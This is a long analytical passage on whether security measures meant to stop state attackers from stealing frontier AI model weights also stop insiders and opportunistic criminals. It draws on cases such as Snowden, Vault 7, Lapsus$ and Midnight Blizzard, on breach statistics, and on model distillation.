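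The argument also assumes that the defences close every route open to the state. Even a developer that reaches SL5 does not meet this premise, because SL5 is meant to stop at best "most" top-priority state operations. Supporters can make the weaker claim that a lesser attacker is no more likely than the state to succeed in a single operation. But that claim still assumes that every route open to the lesser attacker is also open to the state, which is doubtful for an employee. The claim may hold for each attempt by a criminal group, but the group makes many attempts, which raises its overall chance of success.

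### Weaknesses open to every class

In their 2026 study of algorithmic insights, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that some routes of attack require almost no capacity. Their experts rated human intelligence (bribery, elicitation and similar methods) and weaknesses in the defender's own staff and procedures as highly feasible for all five classes of attacker, from amateurs to top-priority state operations. Routes feasible even for amateurs included exposed passwords and keys, wrongly configured systems, former employees, social engineering and compromised software from suppliers. These attacks succeed mainly because of the defender's failures. The experts thought tampering with hardware suppliers was much harder for the two weakest classes.

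The study drew on 20 experts. Ten attended a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and the other ten took part asynchronously. The researchers also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each. Participants answered yes or no to whether each route was feasible, and the researchers combined the answers and converted them to a five-point scale. A high score may therefore mean that most experts thought a route was feasible, not that it would nearly always work. The panel also had few specialists in some areas, with only one listed for supply-chain attacks.

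A more important limitation is that the ratings concern the theft of ideas, which leak much more easily than weights. RAND's 2024 study of weights rated bribery as barely feasible for the two weakest classes of attacker, at 1 out of 5. The two studies differed less on social engineering, which already scored 3 for amateurs in 2024.

Both sides can use the finding. Supporters can point out that a weakness open to everyone is also open to states, so anyone serious about stopping states has to fix it. They are right, so the finding does not refute the inclusion argument. But it counts heavily against cover by implication, because measures designed to defeat special skill will not close a route that needs none, such as an exposed password, which somebody has to find and change.

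### The company around the enclave

RAND defined its security levels for systems, and a company has many. A laboratory that describes itself as "at SL5" may mean that only one isolated network meets that level, while its other systems have ordinary protection.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat it as normal to protect different assets at different levels. They write that a developer might reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its algorithmic insights at level 2 if it thinks attackers are more likely to go after the weights. Such a company can stop more capable attackers from stealing its weights than from stealing its research. The research could be more valuable to a well-equipped rival, because a better training method can improve successive generations of models, while a stolen weight file is only one model.

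RAND considered five settings in which model weights need protection: training, research, internal use, public service through an online interface, and installation at another organisation that runs the model itself. Securing the training cluster does not protect a copy on a customer's premises. If that copy has weaker protection, the attacker will probably choose it. This applies to strong attackers too. *An Attacker Modeling Framework for the Assessment of Cyber-Physical Systems Security* (2020) points out that a highly skilled attacker is not necessarily more likely to choose an attack that demands high skill when an easier one may also succeed.

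Supporters can reply that the coverage assumption is only about stealing weights, so most of this, such as an amateur reading the marketing department's email, doesn't count against it. RAND deliberately left source code, training data and sabotage outside its study. The reply is fair as long as the enclave is really separate from the rest of the company. But people cross that boundary every day, and the company recruits the staff who work inside, maintains their accounts, chooses the suppliers and approves the software. If it does those jobs with SL2 procedures, the enclave's security depends partly on those procedures. The draft SL5 standard's two-person rule and software checks address only some of these weaknesses.

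### What a cumulative list already contains

The best reply to the whole objection is that RAND's benchmarks were never aimed only at states. The levels are cumulative, so a developer that has fully implemented the SL5 list has an insider-threat programme, hardware security keys, supplier reviews and frequent software updates as well as the isolated network. Several of the measures also apply to the wider company network, which reduces the problem of scope. On this reading, the objection applies to planners who skip parts of the list, not to the framework itself.

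Nuclear security offers a precedent. In the US Code of Federal Regulations, the *Purpose and scope* section of the rules on physically protecting nuclear material lists the threats that operators must design against. One is a violent assault by well-trained attackers who are willing to die and have knowledgeable inside help. The section lists an internal threat separately, even though the assault would seem to outrank a lone insider on a single scale. It also lists vehicle bombs on land and water and cyber attack, although some operators are exempt from parts of the list. The regulators accepted that threats differ in kind and required protection against each of them, much as RAND did for OC3.

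Describing attackers by several traits instead of ranking them on a single scale also has problems. Nobody has settled which traits to use. Salter and colleagues named three, Intel moved from eight to nine, and the 2020 paper on attacker modelling describes a literature review that ended with six attacker profiles built from 29 properties. A government that wants to specify how well a company must protect a dangerous model can put one number from 1 to 5 into a rule much more easily than 29 requirements about attackers. The number also gives a rough idea of the budget.

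The reply works for a developer that implements the full list, to the extent that the list itself is adequate. But measures for different attackers can interfere with each other. For example, an isolated network keeps outsiders away, but it can make the very frequent software updates that RAND wants from SL3 onwards slower and harder to carry out. The full list is also expensive, so developers will be under pressure to leave things out. RAND's experts offer little help in deciding what can safely be omitted, because they agreed more about which measures belonged in each benchmark than about which ones contributed most to security.

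## Insiders: people who already have access

The US National Security Agency (NSA) and the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) spend heavily on keeping other states out, yet each lost an enormous collection of secrets to one person who already worked there. These losses are evidence against the coverage assumption. If defences against states also stopped everyone weaker, the agencies' own staff should have been able to take very little.

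The reason the defences failed affects what the failure shows about the coverage assumption. If an agency lacked a whole kind of defence because it was planning for foreign spies, that is evidence against the assumption. If it knew about a suitable control but had not applied it, the assumption may still hold, and the problem is that a long list of measures is hard to apply everywhere.

### Edward Snowden at the NSA

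In March 2012 Edward Snowden moved to Hawaii to work at an NSA site as a systems administrator for the contractor Dell. By May 2013 he had removed more than 1.5 million classified documents, according to the House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016). The Committee found that none of his methods for gathering files required advanced computer skills.

Snowden's job as an administrator gave him most of what he needed, whereas an outside spy would first have had to become an administrator or pass for one. Snowden routinely moved large numbers of files between servers, so his copying set off no alert for abnormal network traffic. The download tools he used were already on the network for administrators. He also searched colleagues' network drives and persuaded several co-workers to give him their security credentials. In 2012 another administrator noticed how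 much storage he was using and asked him about it, and Snowden described a task that fitted his duties.

The government had vetted Snowden. He held a top secret clearance and, after an inconclusive first attempt, passed a polygraph before the move to Hawaii. But the contractor that completed his latest background reinvestigation, in May 2011, did not verify his earlier job at the CIA or speak to his supervisors there. It found no character references beyond the two he had listed, his mother and his girlfriend. The CIA had refused him access to its information in 2010 because of an entry in the intelligence agencies' shared clearance database. The NSA had checked the database too early to see that entry, and the alerts that should have reported the change needed fixing.

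The Committee named three relatively simple changes that would have greatly reduced the loss or prevented it. The NSA could have installed software to detect misuse of bulk-download tools, disabled removable storage on workstations whose users did not need it, and required two people for every transfer to removable storage. Security staff already understood all three, so this was mainly a failure to apply known controls. Press reports revealed the loss in June 2013, after Snowden had told his supervisor that he needed medical treatment and had flown to Hong Kong.

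Snowden and other critics denied the Committee's conclusions, as The Intercept's *Newly Declassified House Intel Report on Snowden Is Rifled With Obvious Falsehoods* (2016) reported. The Committee did not interview Snowden, and it got his co-workers' accounts from officials who had read reports of their interviews, so it had weak evidence for its harsh judgements of his character and motives. Its findings about the missing controls are more reliable, because the NSA drew up a similar list of repairs and auditors later inspected some of those repairs.

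Those repairs went slowly even though the NSA knew what had gone wrong. It started 40 "Secure the Net" initiatives, and its director wanted them all finished by June 2015. In August 2016 the Defense Department Inspector General reported on seven that dealt with privileged access, the extra powers that administrators hold. The NSA had implemented two of them effectively and two partially. It had not fully deployed technology to monitor privileged users, and it had not effectively reduced how many people had privileged access or were allowed to move data onto removable storage. The auditors saw unlocked server racks and sensitive equipment at three of the four sites they visited.

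The auditors had picked the seven because they presented a higher risk, so the other 33 may have gone better. The NSA told Congress in 2015 that it had completed 34 of the 40. Still, three years after a historic loss, and with a written list and the full attention of Congress, the agency had not finished some of the most relevant controls. An AI company that has never had such a shock will probably find it harder to keep up the effort.

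### Vault 7 at the CIA

In March 2017 WikiLeaks announced that it had hacking tools from the CIA's Center for Cyber Intelligence, a collection it called Vault 7. A jury later convicted Joshua Schulte, a software developer who had worked at the centre from 2012 to 2016 and had temporarily been an administrator of one of its servers.

The Justice Department's *Former CIA Officer Joshua Adam Schulte Sentenced To 40 Years In Prison* summarises the trial evidence. Managers moved Schulte to another branch in March 2016 after a dispute with a colleague. In April he gave himself administrator rights over a project they had removed him from. The CIA noticed, warned him, and ordered another division to take over administrator rights from the developers. But Schulte had secretly kept an administrator session open. On 20 April, after his colleagues had gone home, he used it to restore his rights, copy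 the backups of his centre's entire tool archive and delete hundreds of log files. He later sent the files to WikiLeaks from his home computer.

The CIA spotted the warning sign and chose a sensible response, but did not fully carry it out. It learned of the theft almost a year later, when WikiLeaks announced it.

The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) found that the agency's development network did not monitor user activity or robustly audit its servers. Users shared administrator passwords, had no effective restrictions on removable storage, and could access old data indefinitely. Most of the sensitive tools were not in separate compartments, so someone who could reach one could reach many. A redacted excerpt of the report became public after the government introduced it as evidence in court, according to a press release from Senator Ron Wyden's office, *Wyden Questions Intelligence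 Community Cybersecurity Following Damning CIA Report*.

The CIA already monitored activity on its main office network. It had been slow to extend monitoring to specialist "mission" networks like this one, because of how it allocated resources and because staff resisted. The development network still passed certification and met every agency requirement at the time, because the rules did not require monitoring on the network that most needed it. The draft SL5 standard lets a company's own security chief certify a building, and that certification could be similarly misleading if the standard's requirements omit an important control.

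Basic controls were missing elsewhere in the agency too. The House Intelligence Committee cited an August 2016 inspector general's report which found that the CIA had not yet implemented multifactor authentication, such as a physical token, for general or privileged users. RAND asks for multifactor authentication at SL1, the level meant to stop amateurs. An organisation can evidently defend itself against foreign intelligence services for decades and still lack such a basic control.

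The CIA's task force could not tell how much data Schulte had taken, but estimated at least 180 gigabytes and possibly as much as 34 terabytes. It also wrote that if someone had stolen the data for a foreign state and not published it, "we might still be unaware of the loss". It said the same of the vast majority of data on the agency's mission systems.

One of the task force's conclusions supports the idea that large files are easier to protect. The task force judged, with moderate confidence, that WikiLeaks did not have the folder containing the final versions of the tools. The folder was better protected, and WikiLeaks had published older material even though the newer versions were easier to use. The folder also held several terabytes, similar to the size of frontier weights, which made it harder to export. However, the conclusion is only an inference from what WikiLeaks had not published,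 and a loss at the top of the estimated range would have been large enough to include the folder.

### Jack Teixeira and Peter Williams

Jack Teixeira, an airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, maintained computer networks for an intelligence unit. The job required a top secret clearance, which let him read a great deal of intelligence unrelated to his work. Starting in 2022, he shared classified information with friends on Discord, an online chat service. The leak came to light in April 2023, after copies of the documents spread to other sites and reporters noticed them. Teixeira pleaded guilty in 2024, and a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

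An Air Force inspector general's investigation found that supervisors had caught Teixeira looking at intelligence he did not need and told him to stop. Some people in the unit knew about several such incidents and chose not to report them to security officials, although the rules required it. The unit also had no controls to monitor what people printed. Better technology would have helped with the printing, but it could not have made people follow the reporting rule that should have stopped him.

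Peter Williams, who was much more senior, ran Trenchant, a unit of the American defence contractor L3Harris that makes hacking tools for governments. In October 2025 he pleaded guilty to stealing trade secrets. Over about three years he had taken at least eight exploit components, code for taking advantage of software flaws, and sold them to a Russian broker that advertised the Russian government as a customer. The broker promised him millions of dollars in cryptocurrency. According to press accounts of the court documents, the company discovered in 2024 that one of its products had leaked, and Williams oversaw the internal inquiry.

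Of these four cases, Williams's comes closest to one in which a kind of defence was missing. Much less is public about Trenchant's safeguards than about the NSA's or the CIA's, but staff monitoring works badly if the person who receives the reports is the thief. Investigators who answer to somebody outside the unit, and two-person rules that also apply to managers, can address this. Neither appears on a list of defences against network intrusion, so a company that thinks mainly about foreign hackers might never consider them. The case also shows how a state can benefit from an insider it did not recruit, since a foreign government could have bought the tools from the broker.

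### Google and OpenAI

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, uploaded confidential files to a personal account between 2022 and 2023. The files described the chips, networking hardware and management software in the data centres where Google trains AI models. During the same period he became involved with two technology companies in China without telling Google. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven counts of theft of trade secrets.

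Ding had legitimate access to much of what he took. Google monitored data leaving its network but did not stop the uploads as they happened. While Ding was in China, a colleague scanned his badge at a Google office so that he appeared to be at work. Google questioned Ding in early December 2023, after detecting further uploads. It learned only later that month that he had presented himself at an investor event as the head of a Chinese start-up. Google already had monitoring, badge readers and rules on outside work, but Ding got around all of them for more than a year.

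The files were documents and designs, which are tiny compared with model weights, so a limit on outgoing data strict enough to delay the theft of a frontier model would barely have slowed him. His conviction is good evidence that insiders at AI companies steal valuable things, but weaker evidence about how hard the weights would be to take.

A more recent case is still an allegation. TechSpot reported in October 2026 that an OpenAI engineer had been under arrest since 9 October, accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights. The Chinese news site Ifeng reported in November that the engineer had pleaded not guilty. If the allegation is true, the device was meant to record conversations, which network isolation does not protect. No one can conclude from this case which safeguards failed until a court has heard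 the evidence.

### Two models that leaked through authorised recipients

Nobody had to break into the developer in either of the leaks that RAND counted in 2024.

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, in February 2023 and gave the weights to researchers whose applications it approved. About a week later someone posted the weights on a public forum. In January 2024 a model resembling those of the French company Mistral appeared online under another name. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked a compressed version of an older model. Both leaks count as insider cases because insiders include partners as well as employees.

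Neither developer could have prevented its leak by improving security around its own training cluster, because the leaked copies were on the machines of people who were supposed to have them. The leaks resulted more from decisions about who should hold copies than from weak security. Mistral's copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help identify the source of a leak, but this could not undo the leak. A developer can avoid this risk by letting partners use a model over the internet without holding the weights. Meta and Mistral knew about that option and chose wider distribution, which made sense if they valued outside research or customers' convenience above secrecy.

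RAND's count is compatible with the view that nobody has publicly confirmed a theft of frontier weights, because a leak by an approved recipient is different from a break-in. People can also disagree about whether either model was a frontier model, meaning one of the best of its time. The 2026 International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists AI-assisted cyberattacks among the main developments of the previous year, but no theft of weights. That is only weak evidence, because the list is short and covers the whole field. The OpenAI case is also compatible with this view, given the company's statement about its weights.

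The lack of a confirmed theft offers little reassurance. The LLaMA and Mistral leaks became known because somebody posted the models publicly. A state that stole weights would have good reason to keep the theft secret, and the CIA's task force admitted that the agency might have missed a theft of that kind.

### How far the known cases can be trusted

Nobody can tell from famous insider thefts how often defences against insiders succeed, because foiled attempts rarely make the news. Suppose 100 employees try to steal secrets and the defences stop 95. Most of the 95 will fail quietly, perhaps because a blocked transfer discouraged them or because they lost their jobs without a trial. The public will hear mainly about the other five, and judging by those alone, the defences will look useless.

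Successful thefts are also more likely to become known when the stolen material appears in public, as it did with Snowden, Schulte and Teixeira. Spies who pass secrets to a single customer are harder to notice, and Williams went on selling for about three years. The known cases therefore overrepresent people who wanted an audience, and probably underrepresent those who wanted money or worked for a foreign government.

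Even so, the cases are fairly strong evidence against the claim that measures aimed at states are enough by themselves to stop weaker attackers. The NSA and the CIA had secret networks, guarded buildings and staff with government clearances. In both cases an employee carried the data out of the building before it reached the internet, which separation from outside networks does not prevent. Under the draft SL5 standard, the largest transfers go by physical media, so control over those media will matter just as much at an AI company.

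The cases are a poorer test of whether a cumulative list of defences also covers weaker attackers, because neither agency had fully implemented the ordinary measures such a list would contain. Supporters of top-tier defences can fairly point out that the draft SL5 standard includes a two-person rule for operations on the weights, and that the Committee thought a similar rule for removable storage would have stopped Snowden or greatly limited him.

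These cases also don't cleanly refute the coverage assumption. That would require a system that could reliably resist top-tier states but was still breached by an employee. The CIA's development network was not such a system, because it had shared passwords and no monitoring, and a foreign service might have breached it just as easily. The cases do show that an organisation can have the mission, budget and reputation for resisting states and still leave its staff almost unmonitored. A developer who hears that a site has "state-level" security should therefore ask which controls are actually running there.

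### Staff vetting in the draft SL5 standard

The draft SL5 standard (Thiergart et al.) tries to deal with insiders directly by sorting every position in the company into one of five sensitivity levels (SenL), according to how much access the position gives to the protected models and critical infrastructure. Checks, monitoring and obligations increase with the level.

| Level | Main requirements |
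|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Periodic criminal record checks and account audits; a standard confidentiality agreement and acknowledgement of monitoring. SenL-1 is ordinary corporate access. |
| SenL-3 | Adds reporting of foreign contacts and restrictions on second jobs. |
| SenL-4 | Adds interviews with the employee and with referees, notice of travel, and acceptance of two-person rules. Holders still need an escort in the protected areas. |
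| SenL-5 | For custodians of the weights. Adds intensive monitoring of their work on the most restricted systems and restrictions after they leave. Holders may enter protected areas without an escort, but at least two must be present. |

Everyone fills in a detailed disclosure form modelled on the US government's security clearance form. The company repeats the screening every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5. It also rescreens people who move to a more sensitive role or whose behaviour triggers a warning.

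The dates in Snowden's case suggest that the warnings would matter more than scheduled reviews. If the government had reviewed him every 13 months after his May 2011 check, the reviews would have fallen in June 2012 and July 2013. He began his mass downloads in July 2012 and had left the country by June 2013, so the whole theft would have happened between two reviews. Schulte acted even faster, stealing the files within a few weeks of his transfer.

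Both men had quarrelled with colleagues or managers shortly beforehand. About three weeks before he began the downloads, Snowden was reprimanded for an angry email. NIST's catalogue of controls notes that conflicts at work and ongoing disgruntlement often precede some kinds of insider crime. The draft therefore requires an insider-threat programme that brings together information security, personnel security, legal staff and human resources, and that can suspend access. The CIA had lacked this coordination; its task force found that medical, personnel and security offices did not always share what they knew.

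But workplace quarrels are common and theft is rare. In a hypothetical company of 10,000 people, 1,000 have a serious dispute in a given year and one steals something. Even if the thief is always among the 1,000, treating a dispute as proof of danger would wrongly accuse the other 999. Disputes can help a company decide whose access to check, and perhaps whose administrator rights to review after a transfer, but they can't identify a thief.

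Thiergart and colleagues describe the five levels as the closest private vetting can feasibly come to government clearance. They leave open whether private vetting is good enough for SL5 or whether companies need the government's help through classified contracts, shared information or new legal powers. A private company can ask for references and check public records, but it cannot see what an intelligence service knows about an applicant's foreign contacts.

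Government vetting would add that information, but it does not catch everyone. Snowden, Schulte and Teixeira all held government clearances when they took their material. Vetting may have kept out others who would have done the same, so it could still be useful, but these three cases show that it cannot replace controls on what cleared people can copy.

National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, issued in June 2026, directs the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies, and lists personnel vetting as one kind of help they could provide. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* argues that government vetting could get around a problem in California, where most frontier laboratories have their headquarters. If an employer there hires an outside firm to investigate someone, state law requires the employer to disclose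 the nature of the inquiry, get written permission and let the person request a copy of the report. These requirements make it very hard to check confidentially for foreign influence. The article suggests that the government could keep the sensitive information and give the company only a recommendation about access.

Thiergart and colleagues also leave open whether companies can lawfully do the planned monitoring in states with strict privacy laws, such as California and Illinois, and how to screen people who are not US citizens. Just Security cites an estimate that about 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad. It recommends judging people by their contacts and conduct, with the deepest checks for the few who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards. A ban based on nationality would exclude many of the people who build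 the models, and it would not have stopped Snowden, Schulte or Teixeira, who were all Americans.

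## High-volume opportunistic attacks

Criminals who attack thousands of companies start without the access that employees have, but they need only a few attacks to succeed. RAND's feasibility scores apply to single operations, so they don't reflect how much repeated attempts raise the overall chance of success.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose every attempt has the same probability p of success, and the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one tells you nothing about the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore:

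1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 0.001 probability of success, a thousand attempts have about a 63 percent chance of at least one success. If the probability is 0.00001, that chance falls to about 1 percent. To keep the total risk near 1 percent, a defender has to reduce the probability per attempt to about 0.01 divided by the number of attempts. If the number of attempts rises tenfold, the probability per attempt has to fall to a tenth of its previous value.

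RAND's scale cannot distinguish between these two values of p, because both would get its lowest score, 1. An attack with that score can still be a real risk if people try it often. At a p of 0.05, which also scores 1, at least one of 60 independent attempts succeeds about 95 percent of the time. However, a well-run AI developer should have a lower p than the average company assumed in RAND's scores.

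The formula also overestimates the risk when attempts are not independent, as is often the case with attempts on a single company. For example, p might be 0.001 because there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the company left a particular flaw unfixed. A thousand attempts to use that flaw would then all succeed or all fail, so the chance that any of them succeeds is still one in a thousand.

Attempts are closer to independent when they involve different employees, accounts or machines, or are made months apart. A large company provides plenty of this variety, since it keeps hiring people, opening accounts and installing software. Volume helps attackers only where somebody has left a weakness open, or will leave one open later. In those cases, repeated attempts make it likely that at least one will come while the weakness is open.

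A developer estimating its risk should add up the attempts that everyone makes on its own systems, not the attempts that one attacker makes across many companies. A criminal who tries once to break into each of a thousand companies, with a 0.001 chance of success each time, can expect to get into about one of them, but each company faces only one of those attempts.

### Lapsus$

Lapsus$ was a loosely organised group of hackers, some of them teenagers, who attacked dozens of well-known companies and government agencies from late 2021 to late 2022. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Attacks Associated with Lapsus$ and Related Threat Groups* (2023), it had eight to ten known members in April 2022, mainly in Britain and Brazil. The Board, a US panel of officials and industry specialists, received no evidence that any state backed the group. Lapsus$ did not use novel zero-days.

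Lapsus$'s victims included Microsoft, the chip maker Nvidia and Okta, which manages logins for other companies. The Board cited press reports that the group published about 37 gigabytes of Microsoft source code from more than 250 projects. Lapsus$ claimed to have taken a terabyte from Nvidia and released about 150 gigabytes of it, including two certificates used to prove where software comes from. These certificates were later used to sign malicious software.

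Lapsus$ used cheap methods. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that criminals could buy working logins on underground markets and start a low-skill attack for a few thousand dollars, even against well-defended organisations. That budget fits RAND's OC2, although a group of eight to ten people is closer in size to the team of ten in OC3. Board member Robert Joyce wrote of "surprisingly low-cost and well-known techniques" in *Cyber Safety Review Board’s examination of the Lapsus$ attacks* (2023).

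Lapsus$ chose its victims less randomly than criminals who scan the whole internet. It picked famous targets and polled its online followers on whom to attack next. But it spent little effort on each victim and moved on quickly, so a company that had prepared only for patient, well-funded attackers would not have recognised it.

Some of the group's attempts failed. The Board found that organisations with mature, layered defences held up best, and that logins backed by a hardware device resisted the attacks better than codes sent by text message. Expensive software for protecting individual computers did not stop attackers who tricked people into giving them access. RAND asks for hardware keys, one of the most useful defences against these attacks, at SL2, three levels below SL5.

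The Cyber Safety Review Board's review of Lapsus$ is good evidence that a large security budget does not by itself stop cheap attacks, but it doesn't show how often they succeed. The Board approached organisations that had already disclosed an attack, and some known victims declined to take part. Companies that blocked Lapsus$ had little reason to announce it, so the review was likely to miss them.

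The Board also asked how companies could expect to withstand criminal syndicates and states if a loose group that included teenagers could get in so easily. If, as the inclusion argument holds, defences that stop states also stop teenagers, then a company that failed to stop teenagers was not ready for states. The Lapsus$ attacks therefore don't refute the claim that a true SL5 system would stop weaker attackers, because nobody has shown that any of the victims had such a system.

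Some defences designed to stop states would probably have worked very well against Lapsus$. The Board described some of the attacks as "smash-and-grab", with the attackers putting speed ahead of finding the most valuable data. At least once, they boasted publicly while still inside the victim's systems, and the victim cut off the theft. An outbound transfer limit of 10 megabits per second would have let 37 gigabytes out in about eight hours, but a 2-terabyte weight file would have taken 18.5 days. A group that rushed and boasted would have had trouble staying hidden that long.

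The threat of prison did less to restrain Lapsus$. London police arrested seven people in March 2022, and within a week the group announced it was "back from vacation". The FBI last saw the group active in September 2022 and thought arrests had probably caused its decline. The FBI knew of no ransom payments to the group, although other experts told the Board that some victims had paid. An AI developer cannot assume that attackers who have no way to make money from its weights will leave them alone.

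### The Microsoft intrusion disclosed in January 2024

Less than two years after Lapsus$ took Microsoft's source code, another group broke into the company's systems. Microsoft (2024) attributed the attack to Midnight Blizzard, a group sponsored by the Russian state. Starting in late November 2023, the group guessed passwords for many accounts until it got into an old test account. It used that account's permissions to read the email of some senior leaders and of staff in the security and legal departments. Microsoft detected the intrusion on 12 January 2024.

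The test account did not have multifactor authentication, according to Microsoft's *Midnight Blizzard guidance for responders on nation-state attack* (2024). In *Microsoft Executives Hacked*, Schneier (2024) asked why a test account could reach executives' email. A state therefore got into one of the world's largest technology companies through a gap in SL1, RAND's most basic security level.

Critics of the coverage assumption can point out that a much weaker attacker could have guessed the same password. In its statement, Microsoft emphasised how well states fund their hackers, but the first step in this attack needed very little money. As its main remedy, Microsoft promised to apply its current security standards to its old systems and internal processes, even where this caused disruption. Like the NSA before Snowden, Microsoft had a suitable control but had not applied it everywhere.

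Supporters of the inclusion argument can cite the same intrusion. The state chose a basic method, as the argument predicts, so a developer that plans seriously for states also has to find its forgotten accounts. The intrusion supports the premise that states can use the routes open to weaker attackers, but undermines the premise that defenders manage to close every route.

An amateur with the same password, however, might have got stuck in the test account. Microsoft describes Midnight Blizzard as adept at moving from one cloud system to another. Basic weaknesses make it easier for any attacker to get in, but skill still affects what they can reach afterwards.

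In January Microsoft had no evidence that the group had reached source code or AI systems. It later revealed that the group had accessed source code repositories and internal systems, according to ITPro's *Microsoft says Midnight Blizzard hacker group accessed source code and internal systems*. A developer's early statement that an intruder did not access its weights therefore deserves some caution.

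The Midnight Blizzard intruders had about six or seven weeks before Microsoft noticed them. With a limit of 10 megabits per second, that is more than enough time to send out a 2-terabyte weight file, if nobody notices a connection running at full capacity. With a limit of 1 megabit per second, the theft would take about 185 days, so the stricter limit would have protected the file even from an intruder who went undetected for that long.

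### Stolen logins and unpatched software

Two famous cases are too few to show which weaknesses matter most often. The large annual breach reports can help, although they come from companies that sell security services.

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries, from October 2024 to November 2025. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations into targeted attacks during 2025. Sophos' *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) is a survey of organisations that suffered ransomware attacks, in which criminals typically lock or steal data and demand payment. The three give different pictures of how attackers first get in:

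| Report | Sample | Exploited software flaws | Stolen or misused logins | Phishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verizon | 19,905 breaches, excluding errors and insider misuse | 31% | 13% | 16% |
| Mandiant | Its own investigations in 2025 | 32% | 9% | 11% by voice, 6% by email |
| Sophos | 2,158 IT and security leaders at victims of ransomware | 18% | 23% | 24%, plus 26% for malicious email |

Mandiant's 9 percent comes from SecurityWeek's summary of the same findings. Much of the disagreement between the rankings comes from their different samples. Verizon combines cases from almost a hundred contributors, Mandiant draws on its own clients, and Sophos relies on what victims believe happened. An AI developer should not use any one ranking to choose between fixing software and protecting logins.

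Verizon's 13 percent figure probably understates the importance of stolen logins, because it counts only the first way in, and attackers often use stolen logins later. In *Top takeaways from the 2026 Verizon Data Breach Investigations Report*, SpyCloud, which sells protection against stolen logins, quotes Verizon's finding that stolen logins and exploited flaws each played a part in 39 percent of "system intrusion" breaches, the largest group.

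Many organisations leave known flaws open for weeks. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers are already using. In Verizon's 2025 data, which CyberScoop says covers more than 13,000 organisations, only 26 percent of the catalogue's flaws were fully fixed, down from 38 percent a year earlier. The median time for a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. The median organisation also had 50 percent more catalogued flaws to fix than in the year before.

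Repeated attempts exploit these delays. If a company takes 43 days to fix a flaw and attackers test its systems once a day, they get 43 tries while the flaw is open. Isolating the network would put the flaw out of reach of anyone scanning the internet, so this defence, though built for states, also protects against opportunists. But the flaw would still be there, and an employee or an intruder already inside could use it.

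Fixing software flaws is not enough either. Attackers who get in often need greater privileges than their first account gives them. CIS's *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR* cites Verizon's finding that 83 percent of incidents in which attackers gained such privileges involved no software flaw. CIS, which publishes security guidelines, blames faulty settings, excessive permissions and misused logins. Microsoft's test account, which had access to executives' email, had one of these problems.

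These percentages are shares of successful attacks, mostly against organisations very different from an AI developer, so they don't measure the chance that an AI developer will be breached. eSecurity Planet's *2026 Verizon DBIR* reports that about 96 percent of ransomware victims of known size were small or midsize businesses. A frontier developer has a much larger security team than most of these businesses, but it also attracts more determined attackers. The reports are more useful for showing which ordinary weaknesses to look for than for estimating p.

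### When opportunists hand over to specialists

Mandiant's investigations found that some criminal groups specialise in breaking into many organisations by cheap, high-volume methods, then sell or give the access to more capable groups. In ransomware cases, an earlier break-in was the most common starting point, at 30 percent. Ranking attackers on a single scale can therefore understate the risk from an opportunist's break-in.

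The median time between the first break-in and the handover to a second group also fell, from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Mandiant thinks the first group now often works directly for the second and installs the second group's tools during the original break-in. If a security team leaves a minor alert until the next morning, a much more skilled attacker may have had access all night.

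This division of labour weakens the coverage assumption because, if one group can supply access to another, a single operation can combine a criminal group's numbers with a state team's skill. RAND's cumulative classes partly allow for this, but a defender who estimates the risk from each class separately will miss the combination.

A developer can block the combination at either step. It can stop the initial break-in with ordinary measures, or design its systems so that access to one office computer gives no route to the weights. The draft SL5 standard takes the second approach, using an isolated network. Mandiant recommends acting during the first step, before a skilled intruder starts working by hand.

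Mandiant's figures for how long intruders go unnoticed also give a rough test of transfer limits. The median across all its 2025 investigations was 14 days, less than the 18.5 days needed to transfer 2 terabytes at 10 megabits per second. For espionage, and for North Koreans who got jobs as remote IT workers, the median was 122 days, which is more than enough at 10 megabits per second but too short at 1. Cases involving BRICKSTORM, an especially stealthy tool, averaged 393 days, which is long enough even at 1 megabit per second.

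The comparison is approximate, because Mandiant's clients were mostly guarding ordinary networks and a developer should watch its weight enclave far more closely. But it supports the argument that a limit strict enough to stop patient state attackers leaves a wide margin against opportunists.

### Copying a model through its answers

Attackers can also copy much of what a model can do without stealing its weights, by collecting a high volume of its answers and training another model on them. This is called distillation. In September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and CISA warned that six AI companies based in China had distilled Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok on an industrial scale (eSecurity Planet, *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, 2026).

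The warning comes from agencies of a government that is competing with China over AI, so readers should treat its account of the six companies as an accusation. Mandiant also lists distillation among current threats, citing research by Google's threat intelligence group. Google owns Mandiant and is one of the alleged victims, so this is not independent confirmation.

Someone distilling a model gains a little from nearly every answer, so distillation doesn't fit well with calculations that assume an attacker makes many attempts and needs only one to succeed. No single request has to get past a defence, and many may look like normal use. To detect distillation, a developer has to notice a pattern across a huge number of requests, possibly from many accounts.

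Defences around the weights do almost nothing to stop attackers from collecting a model's answers in bulk, because a model that serves the public has to send its answers out. A million answers of 4 kilobytes each total 4 gigabytes, or 1/500 of a 2-terabyte weight file. A transfer limit that delays the theft of the weights for weeks would let those answers through in under an hour. The isolated network in the draft SL5 standard avoids the problem only because it doesn't serve the public.

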